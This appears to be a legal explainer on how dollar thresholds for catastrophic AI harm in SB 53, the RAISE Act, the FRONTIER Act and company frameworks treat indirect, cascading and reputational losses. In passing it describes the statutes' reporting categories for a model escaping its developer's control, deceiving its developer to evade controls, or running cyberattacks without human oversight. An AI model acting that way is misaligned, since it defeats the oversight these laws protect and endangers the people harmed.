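# How indirect, cascading and reputational losses count towards dollar thresholds for AI harm

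## Which AI laws and company policies use a dollar threshold

Several laws, bills and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) define their gravest category of harm partly by a sum of money. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, concerns the risk that an AI model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property, in a single incident. Investigators can usually agree on the number of deaths, but the dollar figure is harder to settle. Two people who agree on every fact of an incident can still disagree on whether it caused $1 billion of harm, because one counts only repair bills and the other also counts lost sales, customers' losses and business that never came back.

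A severity threshold is the amount of harm at which a legal duty, power, exemption or company commitment begins to apply. A counting rule determines which losses, borne by whom and over what period, count towards that amount.

Suppose hackers lock a bakery's till and ordering system. The owner pays a technician $2,000 and finds $500 missing from the business account. This $2,500 is direct loss, which is what the attacked organisation spends, or has stolen or destroyed, because of the event. The bakery closes for two days and loses $3,000 of income. This is indirect loss, which is income that anyone loses because the event interrupted activity or changed behaviour. A café that makes its sandwiches with the bakery's bread loses $1,000. This is cascading loss, an indirect loss that reaches other organisations through supply chains or shared technology. Over the next few months, the bakery loses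 another $4,000 because some customers hear that thieves took card numbers and buy their bread elsewhere. This is reputational loss, an indirect loss that arises because customers, lenders or partners trust an organisation less.

The bakery's break-in therefore cost $2,500 or $10,500, depending on the counting rule. If the departed customers now shop at the bakery across the road, their $4,000 is a transfer, a loss to one party that is a gain to another, and the town as a whole is only $6,500 poorer. Of these three totals, only $10,500 exceeds a $10,000 threshold.

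### Laws and bills

The American laws with a severity threshold apply to developers of "frontier models", the most powerful general-purpose AI models. The statutes identify these as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The table lists the thresholds roughly by date.

| Law or bill | Money | Deaths or serious injuries | Status in December 2026 | What depends on the threshold |
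|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | At least $500 million | "Mass casualties", no number | Vetoed in September 2024 | Ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm; safety protocol; safeguards; audits |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | At least $1 billion | 100 or more | Replaced by the amended act | Ban on deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm; safety protocol; incident reports |
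| California SB 53 | More than $1 billion | More than 50 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety framework; risk assessments; incident reports within 15 days; whistleblower protection |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended (S.8828) | More than $1 billion | More than 50 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Framework; risk assessments; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than $1 billion | More than 50 | Signed on 7 July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly outside audit and whistleblower protection |
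| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than $1 billion | More than 50 | Introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to committee; update announced in November | Framework; audits; incident reports; outside verification; emergency orders |

SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, was the most demanding of the state measures and had the lowest dollar threshold. It called its worst category of harm "critical harm". According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the $500 million threshold applied when a model gave precise instructions for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or acted on its own in ways that would be criminal for a human. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons had a separate test of mass casualties, and a catch-all covered "other comparably severe threats". The bill would have barred developers from using or releasing a model that carried an unreasonable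 risk of critical harm, so the estimate of possible losses could have decided whether a product reached the market.

California's SB 53, which followed a year later, sets a higher dollar threshold and imposes lighter duties. It defines a "catastrophic risk", and the full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model must "materially contribute" to the harm. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

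The casualty and dollar thresholds are alternatives. An incident that kills 60 people qualifies even if it damages no property, so a pandemic or nerve-gas attack that deadly would count without any estimate of its financial losses. The dollar threshold matters for incidents that physically harm few people, most obviously cyberattacks. In a cyberattack, interrupted business can make up a large part of the total loss and repairs only a modest part.

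The duties under SB 53 fall mostly on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, summarise their assessments when they release a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risk from models they use internally. The law does not ban releases. Violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The law also protects employees who work on these risks if they report a specific and substantial danger "resulting from a catastrophic risk", so a whistleblower's protection may depend on how much financial damage a model could plausibly cause.

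New York and Illinois adopted California's definition almost word for word. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an alert from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, calls the three definitions "virtually identical". The version of New York's act that legislators first passed in 2025 had instead set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries and, like SB 1047, banned deploying models above a certain risk. The remaining differences between the three laws concern enforcement. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), both newer laws allow 72 hours for an incident report, where California allows 15 days, and both raise the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeated violations. Only Illinois requires an independent auditor to check each large developer's compliance every year. That auditor sees unredacted documents and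 is the first outsider under any of these laws who might routinely ask how a company estimated its possible losses.

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill in Congress with the same numbers. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents it as a national, risk-based framework. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space, and Technology. Targeted News Service reported that Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text still to come. The definition in the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), follows California's closely but extends the weapons clause to cyber weapons. The $1 billion test could therefore apply when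 a human hacker gets otherwise unavailable help from a model.

The federal bill would keep the same dollar threshold as the state laws but attach greater consequences to crossing it. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", with penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying. The largest developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a licensed private body that continuously assesses their safety measures. The bill would bar states from imposing new obligations of their own on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, a clause that the summary describes as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes.

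A rival federal proposal, the SAFE AI Act, is less settled. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline on 19 November 2026 and a discussion draft on 2 December (Targeted News Service, *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy, Don Beyer Release Discussion Draft Text*, 2026). *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes emergency authority over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" and says states would be free to go further, but it gives no dollar figure. The familiar pair of numbers recurs in a draft bill from the AI company Anthropic, which Kyrylenko (2026) reported on in October in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*.

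The severity threshold is easy to confuse with other dollar figures in these texts. SB 53 applies its $500 million figure to a developer's revenue, while SB 1047 used the same amount for damage. The FRONTIER Act has a second $1 billion figure, for a developer's spending on AI over three years. The Under Secretary of Commerce could by regulation raise the federal figures that determine which developers are covered, partly to allow for inflation. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. Neither provision applies to the $1 billion harm threshold, so inflation will slowly lower it in real terms unless legislators amend it.

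### Company policies

AI companies also write severity thresholds into their own safety policies, which commit them to certain tests and safeguards for dangerous models. The dollar amounts vary far more than those in the laws. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defined "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A model that could create a new way to cause harm on that scale, or add to an existing one, needed stronger safeguards before release. xAI set a much lower threshold in its draft risk management framework of February 2025. The company promised heightened safeguards against requests that carried a real risk of more than 100 deaths, or more than $1 billion in damages, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

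Other large developers have mostly described what a model can do without stating a dollar amount for the harm that could result. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of catastrophe, but the thresholds that triggered safeguards in its 2024 and 2025 versions were capabilities, such as being able to help a person with basic technical training make a biological weapon. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used "critical capability levels", points at which a model without safeguards could add to the risk of severe harm. Meta's framework of February 2025 listed catastrophic outcomes, including widespread economic damage through fraud, but put no figure on them. That same month, Microsoft rated capabilities from low to critical. Companies revise these policies often, so these descriptions apply only to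 the versions dated here.

A company that uses a capability threshold doesn't have to calculate losses in dollars, but it may still rely on a rough estimate of damage. Someone has to decide why one level of hacking skill is critical and a lower one is not, and that presumably depends on how much damage they think the skill could do.

OpenAI's threshold is hundreds of billions of dollars, and hardly any single organisation could lose that much directly from one event. A cyberattack would reach that figure, if at all, through interrupted activity and cascading losses across many firms, so a company that excluded those losses would have a threshold that cyberattacks could not in practice reach. At $1 billion, some attacks might reach the threshold on direct losses alone, and others only if all losses are counted.

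Since January 2026, SB 53 (in AGORA's text) has required every large developer to explain in its published framework how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which the statute defines as harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. A company whose own threshold is in the hundreds of billions of dollars must therefore also consider one at least two hundred times lower. The statute allows several tiers of thresholds and leaves their design to the company, but it penalises a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. A developer that included a rule for counting losses in its framework would have to follow it, while one that included no such rule could choose a method case by case.

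### Judging a risk in advance and classifying an event afterwards

Developers and regulators use these thresholds before any incident to estimate the harm a model could cause, and people also use them after an incident to assess the harm it caused. The same $1 billion means something rather different in each case.

Assessing a model before it causes any harm means estimating how likely a loss is as well as how large it would be. A developer preparing a release might test whether the model can break into a corporate network without human help, then try to estimate who the victims would be, how long the outage would last and how much everyone who depends on the network would lose. SB 53 requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material", and gives no percentage for either word. Two assessors who agree about the model's hacking ability may reach opposite conclusions because one includes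 the losses of the victim's customers, which can move the plausible worst case from $300 million to $3 billion.

California's law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. As long as there is no official rule for counting losses, a developer that leaves out cascading losses and announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk can probably argue that its method was reasonable.

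Under the FRONTIER Act, the independent verifiers would also judge whether a developer's safeguards make a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both. The rule for counting losses would therefore matter even well above the $1 billion threshold, because a $50 billion loss would weigh more in that comparison than a $2 billion loss.

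After an event, the main question is whether the developer must report it. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and loss of control of a model both count if they result in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The last category is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". If an AI system carries out a cyberattack that injures nobody and involves no such deception, only this last category could apply, and the duty to report may depend on whether the losses came to $900 million or $1.1 billion. The July text of the FRONTIER Act relies less on total losses, because it would make any loss of control of a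 frontier model, and any unauthorised access to its weights, reportable without requiring an injury or a minimum loss.

The wording of the last category is also ambiguous, because the legislature defined catastrophic risk in terms of future harm and then reused the definition for harm that has already happened. The more natural reading is that the actual harm must exceed $1 billion or 50 people. But one could also argue that a risk of a billion-dollar loss has materialised when the feared attack takes place but costs only $200 million, through luck or quick work by defenders. This second reading would include near misses, which are often the most informative incidents for a safety regulator. It would also mean that the advance estimate determines whether an incident counts, even after the actual losses are known.

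Reporting deadlines also make indirect losses hard to count. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it, and the New York and Illinois laws give 72 hours. Repair costs may be roughly clear by then, but losses from lost contracts and departed customers will not be. In the bakery's case, the largest single loss took months to appear. California lets a developer amend a report, but that only helps if the developer has already filed one. It does not settle when the reporting period starts for an incident that looked like a $400 million loss in its first week and passed $1 billion in its sixth month.

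The federal bill's emergency orders would combine the two uses. An "imminent catastrophic risk" can be present or impending, so the Secretary of Commerce might have to act while an attack was still spreading, with some losses already incurred and most still to be estimated. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would lapse after 45 days, while a final order would need a written finding. The developer could demand an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. If the danger was mainly financial, the developer's lawyers would have good reason to ask which losses the government had counted to reach $1 billion.

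## Which losses the wording covers

The dollar test in SB 53 counts one kind of harm, "damage to, or loss of, property". In AGORA's copy of the act, section 22757.11(l) defines property as "tangible or intangible property". Section 22757.16 excludes losses in the value of equity, meaning shares and other ownership stakes in a company. The act does not define damage or loss, and its definition of catastrophic risk does not mention income, profit, repair costs or customers.

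SB 53 counts both tangible (physical) property, such as a server, and intangible (non-physical) property, such as a patent or a bank balance, but it doesn't explain what makes something property. Section 654 of California's Civil Code, in Justia's *Title 1. Nature Of Property* (2010), defines ownership as the right to possess and use a thing to the exclusion of others, and property as whatever people can own. Section 655, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2025), lists what people can own, including physical objects, "all obligations" (debts and other enforceable promises), trade marks and the goodwill of a business. Section 654 defines property only for the Civil Code, and SB 53's main provisions are in the Business and Professions Code. A court looking for the ordinary legal meaning would probably still start with the Civil Code.

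"Damage to" property is harder to interpret. Read narrowly, it covers only the value of whatever the incident destroyed, spoiled or took. Read broadly, it also covers the financial consequences, such as the income a manufacturer loses while its computers are down.

Two parts of the act favour the broad reading. One is an instruction to construe the act liberally "to effectuate its purposes". The other is the equity exclusion, which would have little point if only damaged or stolen things counted, because a share can lose value without being damaged or stolen. A developer could reply that legislators often add a clause only to remove doubt, and that courts have traditionally read statutes that impose penalties narrowly.

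The act's whistleblower chapter, in the Labor Code, repeats the definition of catastrophic risk and the equity exclusion. It also uses several other definitions from the main chapter, but not the definition of property. The omission looks like an oversight, but it gives a company some basis for arguing that intangible property doesn't count when an employee claims whistleblower protection.

### How the phrase changed during 2025

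An earlier version of SB 53 referred to more than $1 billion "in damage to rights in money or property", according to *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 16 July. Amendments of 5 September replaced this with the present wording and added the equity exclusion.

A second analysis under the same title, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes legislators made "to address opposition concerns", including the equity exclusion and, more vaguely, "narrowing and refining various definitions". It does not explain why "rights in money" disappeared or which opponents asked for the equity clause. It also loosely describes that clause as an exemption for risks that would result in lost equity value. Taken literally, that would exempt an attack that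 destroyed $2 billion of data as long as the victim's shares also fell. The enacted section excludes only the fall in share value from the total.

The effect of the new phrase is hard to judge. Money is property, so dropping the word "money" does not exclude stolen cash. Claims to money, such as unpaid invoices, are probably still covered too, because the Civil Code treats obligations as things people can own. The words "loss of" show that theft counts even when the stolen thing is undamaged. The same amendments expressly added intangible property, which suggests that the test is not limited to physical destruction. A developer will still argue that the legislature was narrowing the bill, so the new phrase should cover less than the old one.

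### Data, money and repairs

Destroyed data is clearly covered in most cases. If an attacker wipes a company's only copy of its engineering designs, the company has lost intangible property. The best argument against counting data, that nobody owns bare information, is much weaker for designs, software and business records than for a list of facts. Whether copied data is covered is arguable, because the company still has the files. Publishing trade secrets may destroy their value, but it is hard to name any property the company loses if the files contain customers' home addresses.

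The wording also clearly covers stolen funds, and SB 53 lists theft among the conduct that can create a catastrophic risk. The only real argument is about the amount, for instance whether to subtract money that banks recover a month later. The full sum counts even though the thief gains what the victim loses, so the test doesn't measure the net loss to society.

A ransom is covered almost as clearly, because extortion is on the same list and the victim gives up money that it would otherwise have kept. A developer could argue that the payment is a business expense because the company chose to pay to avoid a larger loss, but that argument would also exclude the wallet that a robbery victim hands over.

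Restoration costs are clearly covered when they pay to repair something the attack damaged, because repair cost is a standard measure of property damage. Whether other spending after an attack counts is arguable. A company may pay investigators who find nothing wrong, write to a million customers, hire lawyers and buy better security. The best reason to count this spending is that the attack prompted it. However, none of it repairs damaged property, and the better security improves on what the company had before.

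### Lost income

Whether the victim's own lost profit counts is arguable, and for many cyberattacks it will be the most important item in dispute. The best argument for counting it is that ownership under section 654 includes the right to use a thing, so an attacker who locks a company out of its own systems has taken away part of what the company owns. The profit the company would have made during the lockout is one way to value the lost use. A law that names cyberattacks would also miss much of the harm they do if it ignored interrupted business.

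On the other hand, nobody owns a profit they have not yet earned. "Loss of property" is narrower than "loss", and the drafters could have written "economic loss" or "lost revenue". The argument from use also depends on the attacker having disabled something. If a shop with intact systems closes for a week as a precaution, its lost sales don't correspond to any damaged or missing property.

There is also an argument for counting a customer's lost profit, but it is weaker. SB 53 does not limit the count to the property of the organisation attacked, so one could argue that an outage damages a customer's service contract, which is an enforceable promise the customer owns. The more natural view is that the customer still has its contract and can sue for breach, and that its factory, stock and bank balance are unchanged.

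SB 53's wording separates property from income rather than direct losses from indirect ones, so it covers some cascading losses. If an attack on a cold-storage company spoils a supermarket's food, the supermarket has lost tangible property, and the food counts just as the storage company's wrecked equipment does. If the supermarket merely sells less that week, it is arguable whether the lost sales count.

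### Goodwill and share prices

Reputational loss could count towards the threshold as damage to goodwill. Section 14100 of California's Business and Professions Code defines goodwill as "the expectation of continued public patronage" (Justia's *Chapter 1. Good Will* (2010)). Under section 14102, goodwill "is property and is transferable" (Counsel Stack's *California § 14102* (2026)). A California appeal court, in an opinion on FindLaw about a partnership's assets, held that goodwill includes the business expected from existing customers as well as from the general public.

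California law treats goodwill as property, and SB 53 counts intangible property, so the goodwill a company loses when customers leave after an attack arguably counts. In one respect this argument is better than the one for lost profit, because goodwill is a recognised asset that the company had before the attack and has less of afterwards.

The best counterargument is Sullivan's opinion for a unanimous California Supreme Court in *Community Redevelopment Agency v. Abrams* (1975). A Los Angeles agency had taken the land under a pharmacy that Arthur Abrams had run for 27 years, for a project that also cleared the neighbourhood where his customers lived. Abrams, who was 64 and had arthritis, could not start again elsewhere. The trial court found that the project had destroyed the pharmacy's goodwill but awarded nothing for it, and the Supreme Court agreed.

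Sullivan accepted that goodwill is property under California's statutes but held that it is not the form of property for which the constitution requires compensation. The opinion relied on a treatise that described damage to a business as vaguer than an ordinary taking of property, and noted that a competitor or a more popular street could also destroy a business. So even if one law calls something property, whether another law counts it depends on the second law's purpose.

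A developer could add that California's legislature names goodwill when it wants to count it. While Abrams's case was pending, the legislature passed a statute making goodwill partly compensable when the government takes land. SB 53 does not name goodwill. But the 1975 decision concerned the constitution, and it repeated an older rule that the legislature is free to protect goodwill. The legislature may have done so in SB 53 by using the words "intangible property".

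Sullivan also discussed *Kimball Laundry* (1949), in which the US Supreme Court required compensation for a laundry's customer connections after the government took over its plant during the Second World War. The laundry could not move those customers elsewhere during the takeover. A company locked out of its systems for two months is in a somewhat similar position, although the attacker does not take over the business. Whether lost goodwill counts remains arguable, because the wording slightly favours counting it but the loss is difficult to prove.

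The equity exclusion clearly covers a fall in share price, whether the shares are in the victim, the AI developer or any other company. It does not obviously cover bonds, which are debt, so a bondholder whose investment loses value after an attack could claim damage to intangible property. It also does not cover shares that a hacker steals, because their owner has lost the shares themselves.

The exclusion of equity losses also leaves open whether the reputational damage that makes a share price fall counts. A developer might argue that counting lost goodwill would bring the excluded loss back in, because a company's share price already reflects its goodwill. The counterargument is that the legislature excluded equity and could have excluded goodwill too, but did not.

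These disputes could decide whether an incident passes the threshold. Suppose a break-in causes losses 100,000 times as large as the bakery's. The thieves take $50 million and repairs cost $200 million, so $250 million is clearly covered. If the $400 million from departed customers counts as lost goodwill, the total rises to $650 million. Counting the victim's $300 million of lost income brings it to $950 million. The incident passes the threshold, at $1.05 billion, only if the assessor also counts the $100 million lost by business customers.

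### The wording of other bills and policies

Most of the other texts use broader or vaguer terms than SB 53.

| Text | What the sum measures | Definition of property | Excludes lost equity value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | "Damage" | None | No |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | "Damages to rights in money or property" | None | No |
| SB 53, July 2025 version | "Damage to rights in money or property" | None | No |
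| SB 53, as enacted | "Damage to, or loss of, property" | Tangible or intangible | Yes |
| RAISE Act, as amended | "Damage to, or loss of, property" | Tangible or intangible | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "Damage to, or loss of, property" | Includes tangible or intangible | Yes |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | "Economic damage" | None | No |

SB 1047 probably covered lost income. One of its clauses, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), concerned conduct by a model that results in "death, great bodily injury, property damage, or property loss", and separately required mass casualties or $500 million "of damage". The drafters wrote "property damage" where they meant it, which suggests that plain "damage" covered more. The clause on attacks against critical infrastructure did not mention property at all, which weakens the opposing view that the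 $500 million measured only the property damage mentioned in the first clause.

The original version of the New York State Senate's *RAISE act* (2025) used the plural "damages", which in law usually means court-awarded compensation. Courts often award lost profits, so the word gives some support to counting them. The original version did not exclude losses in equity value, so one could argue that a fall in share price counted too, because a share is a right in property.

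New York's present wording came out of a wider negotiation over the act. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that took much of its text from California. The amended act has the same money test and definition of property as California's law (New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026)) and a separate section excluding lost equity value (New York State Senate's *Loss of equity* (2026)). Because New York adopted so much of California's law at once, the new wording is weak evidence of what New York's legislators thought about lost income or goodwill.

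The FRONTIER Act also excludes equity, but its drafting is clumsier than California's. In the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the definition of property "includes" tangible or intangible property and "does not include the loss of value of equity". A loss of value is not something anyone owns, so it makes little sense as an exception to a list of property. A court would probably still apply it as California's version reads, because the purpose is clear. A larger difference is that no single state's law would govern the meaning of "property" in a federal statute, so California's sections on goodwill would be only one example of how American law treats goodwill.

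OpenAI's framework uses the phrase "economic damage", which does not require a link to property and most naturally includes lost output and income across the economy. It could even include a stock-market crash. But the phrase could mean either the sum of everyone's private losses or the harm to the economy as a whole. Under the second meaning, money a thief takes from a victim, or sales a company loses to a rival, would mostly not count. xAI's draft referred to "damages", which raises the same question as New York's original wording.

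### How older laws count the same losses

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, has a much fuller definition. It separates "damage" from "loss", which is a sum of money. vLex's *§ 7.06 Civil Liability Under the CFAA* defines damage as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data or systems. A court opinion on Justia quotes the Act's definition of loss as "any reasonable cost to any victim". This includes the cost of responding to the offence, assessing the damage and restoring data, as well as lost revenue and other consequential damages "incurred because of interruption of service". One way a victim can qualify to sue is by showing losses of at least $5,000 to one or more persons within a year.

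The wording is close to a complete counting rule, since it covers the kinds of cost, the people who bear them and the period. The victim's lost profit during an outage clearly counts. It is doubtful that sales lost because customers no longer trust the company count, since distrust drives those customers away, not the interruption itself.

In *Dice Corporation v. Bold Technologies LTD*, the parties disputed whether this wording requires a claimant to show an interruption of service. The plaintiff argued that response costs qualify without one, and that the requirement applies only to the lost revenue and other consequences in the second half of the definition.

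The US Supreme Court commented on these definitions in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database for money had not exceeded his authority, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper. In support, the Court observed that the definitions of damage and loss "focus on technological harms", such as corrupted files. Defendants can use this remark to argue that general commercial harm should not count towards the total, but it doesn't remove lost revenue from a definition that explicitly includes it.

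In a dispute over SB 53, a regulator can cite this act as evidence that American law already treats interrupted business as part of the cost of hacking. A developer can answer that California's drafters could have copied the act's detailed wording but chose the word "property" instead.

The federal Sentencing Guidelines tie punishment for fraud partly to the victims' losses. The U.S. Sentencing Commission defines loss as pecuniary harm, meaning harm that is monetary or "readily measurable in money", which excludes emotional distress and "harm to reputation". Because the text classes reputation with other non-economic harms, a prosecutor could argue that the exclusion covers the damaged reputation itself but not the measurable income lost as a result. For example, the loss of a $10 million contract is monetary even if the customer cancelled out of distrust.

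The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) took effect on 1 November 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe's *the inflation adjustment 2026 sentencing amendments explained*, the most consequential change raises the dollar thresholds to account for inflation, for the first time in more than a decade. Benesch, another law firm, adds in *New Sentencing Guidelines for Economic Crimes Effective November 1, 2026* (2026) that the new guidelines shift some attention to noneconomic injury to victims. A judge may therefore be able to give weight to a ruined reputation without converting it into dollars, but SB 53's money test does not allow this.

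Tort law, which governs when one person must compensate another for harm, distinguishes most sharply between damage to property and lost income. Under the pure economic loss rule, a person who carelessly causes financial loss generally does not have to pay for it unless the claimant also suffered injury or property damage. If a careless driver hits a bridge and closes it, the bridge's owner can recover the cost of repairs, but shopkeepers on the far side usually cannot recover their lost sales. The California Supreme Court applied the rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), when businesses near a leaking gas-storage site sued over customers they had lost after thousands of residents moved away.

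This rule is probably a developer's best precedent against counting a customer's lost profit, since it treats such losses as different in kind from property damage. It is less useful against counting the victim's own lost profit, because a claimant whose property is damaged can often recover the income lost as a result.

Courts adopted the rule largely because one accident can cause financial losses to an almost unlimited number of people, and paying for all of them could ruin a defendant. That concern hardly arises under SB 53, because passing the threshold doesn't require a developer to compensate anyone. The rule decides who must pay for a loss rather than whether a loss occurred, and everyone in the gas-leak case could agree that the businesses had lost money.

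### Who could settle the meaning

As of early December 2026, no court or agency appears to have interpreted the property wording in any of these AI texts. California's Attorney General could bring the question to court by seeking a penalty from a developer that failed to report an incident. An employee could raise it first by suing over retaliation under the whistleblower chapter, because a judge might then have to decide whether the danger the employee reported was a catastrophic risk.

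California has not specifically assigned any agency to clarify the definition. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations do not have to cover "property" or "catastrophic risk". The Office of Emergency Services must ask anyone reporting an incident why it qualifies, so the Office may be the first to see how developers count losses. But those reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them.

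Other governments may have more room to issue guidance. New York's amended act puts an office within the state's financial regulator in charge of implementing it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, including how developers identify their risk thresholds. That power might include making a rule on whether to count lost income and goodwill.

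## Which losses belong to the AI model and to one incident

For property damage to count towards SB 53's $1 billion threshold, the developer's work on the AI model must "materially contribute" to the damage, and the damage must arise from "a single incident". The act doesn't define either phrase, and applying either one can reduce a total by hundreds of millions of dollars.

### How much the model must contribute

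SB 53's list of qualifying conduct excludes some attacks regardless of how much money the victims lose. Its clause on cyberattacks covers only a model that acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal gets a chatbot to write convincing emails and does the rest by hand, that clause does not apply. It is less clear whether the clause applies when a criminal names a target and leaves the model to break in alone, because choosing a target is a form of supervision, though perhaps not a meaningful one.

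For attacks that fit the list, SB 53's causation test is fairly easy to meet, because many things can contribute to the same loss. In negligence cases, California courts generally treat a cause as a "substantial factor" if it is more than remote or trivial, and a regulator would probably argue that "materially" in SB 53 should be read similarly.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* used a stronger verb, covering models that would "cause or materially enable" a critical harm. Enabling an attack means making it possible, or at least practicable. A model that helped experienced hackers finish a week sooner might contribute to the damage without enabling it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) may have the strictest wording. This 2 June discussion draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, who introduced the FRONTIER Act seven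 weeks later, refers to damage "as a result of" a model's conduct. American courts often take such words to mean that the damage would not have happened without that conduct.

New York's RAISE Act originally used the same phrase as SB 1047 but added a clause about people who come between the developer and the harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) counted harm by "an intervening human actor" only if it met three conditions. Suppose a hacker persuades a model to write malicious software and uses it to shut down a chain of hospitals. None of the hospitals' losses count unless all three conditions are met. First, the developer's activities must have been a substantial factor in the harm, which they were if the hacker could not have written the software alone. Second, the hacker's conduct must have been reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence"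 of those activities, not just a possible one. Third, it must have been reasonably possible to prevent or reduce the harm with a different design, better security or a safety protocol.

The law firm Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* describes this clause as a legal defence. It paraphrases the first condition as being a substantial factor in enabling the harm "or increasing the likelihood" of it, which is easier to satisfy than the bill's phrase, "bringing about the harm". California's definition, which New York later adopted, has no equivalent clause, so a developer who blames a human attacker must argue that the model's contribution was not material.

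Indirect losses make causation even harder to establish, because other people's decisions come between the attack and the loss. For example, a retailer might switch off healthy systems as a precaution, or a bank might refuse to renew a victim's loan. Under New York's original clause, a developer could have argued that the retailer or the bank inflicted the resulting loss. That argument seems weak, since the legislators presumably had attackers in mind and many companies would switch off their systems during an attack. The argument is stronger for losses further along the chain. If a supplier goes bankrupt nine months later, its old debts may have contributed more than the attack did.

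### What would have happened without the model

SB 53 excludes two kinds of harm to which a model adds little. One is harm from information that people could already find in much the same form without using a foundation model, the act's term for a broad, general-purpose AI model. A developer can therefore rely on this exclusion if a textbook contains the same instructions, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot.

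SB 1047 had a narrower exclusion, which covered information only if it was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". In the online discussion *My takes on SB 1047*, one participant used this phrase to dispute the common claim that the bill exempted all public information. A developer could still have been responsible for a technique that only specialists knew how to find. SB 53 does not mention ordinary people, so its exclusion is wider in that respect. It may still not cover a method that a model assembles from fifty scattered papers, because no substantially similar version existed before.

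The other exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". This matters for cyberattacks, in which a model may run hacking tools that anyone can download.

Neither exclusion settles how much of a loss to attribute to a model that made a real but partial difference. Suppose hackers let a model loose on a group of logistics companies, which lose $1.2 billion of property. Investigators conclude that the same hackers, using only their older tools, would have caused $900 million of damage. The model added the rest by getting into more networks before anyone noticed:

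$1.2 billion − $900 million = $300 million

The loss is above the threshold if the whole attack counts, but less than a third of the threshold if only the added loss counts.

SB 53's wording supports counting the whole attack. The $1 billion threshold applies to the damage, and the developer's activities need only contribute materially to it. The exclusion for other software also has no provision for counting only a share of the damage. A developer's best reply is that the model contributed nothing to the first $900 million. California courts usually refuse to treat conduct as a substantial factor in harm that would have occurred without it, so a judge might divide the loss into $900 million from the older tools and $300 million from the model.

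Oddly, if the whole loss counts, a model that added 5% to a $10 billion attack passes the threshold as long as 5% is material, while a model that caused $900 million of damage by itself does not.

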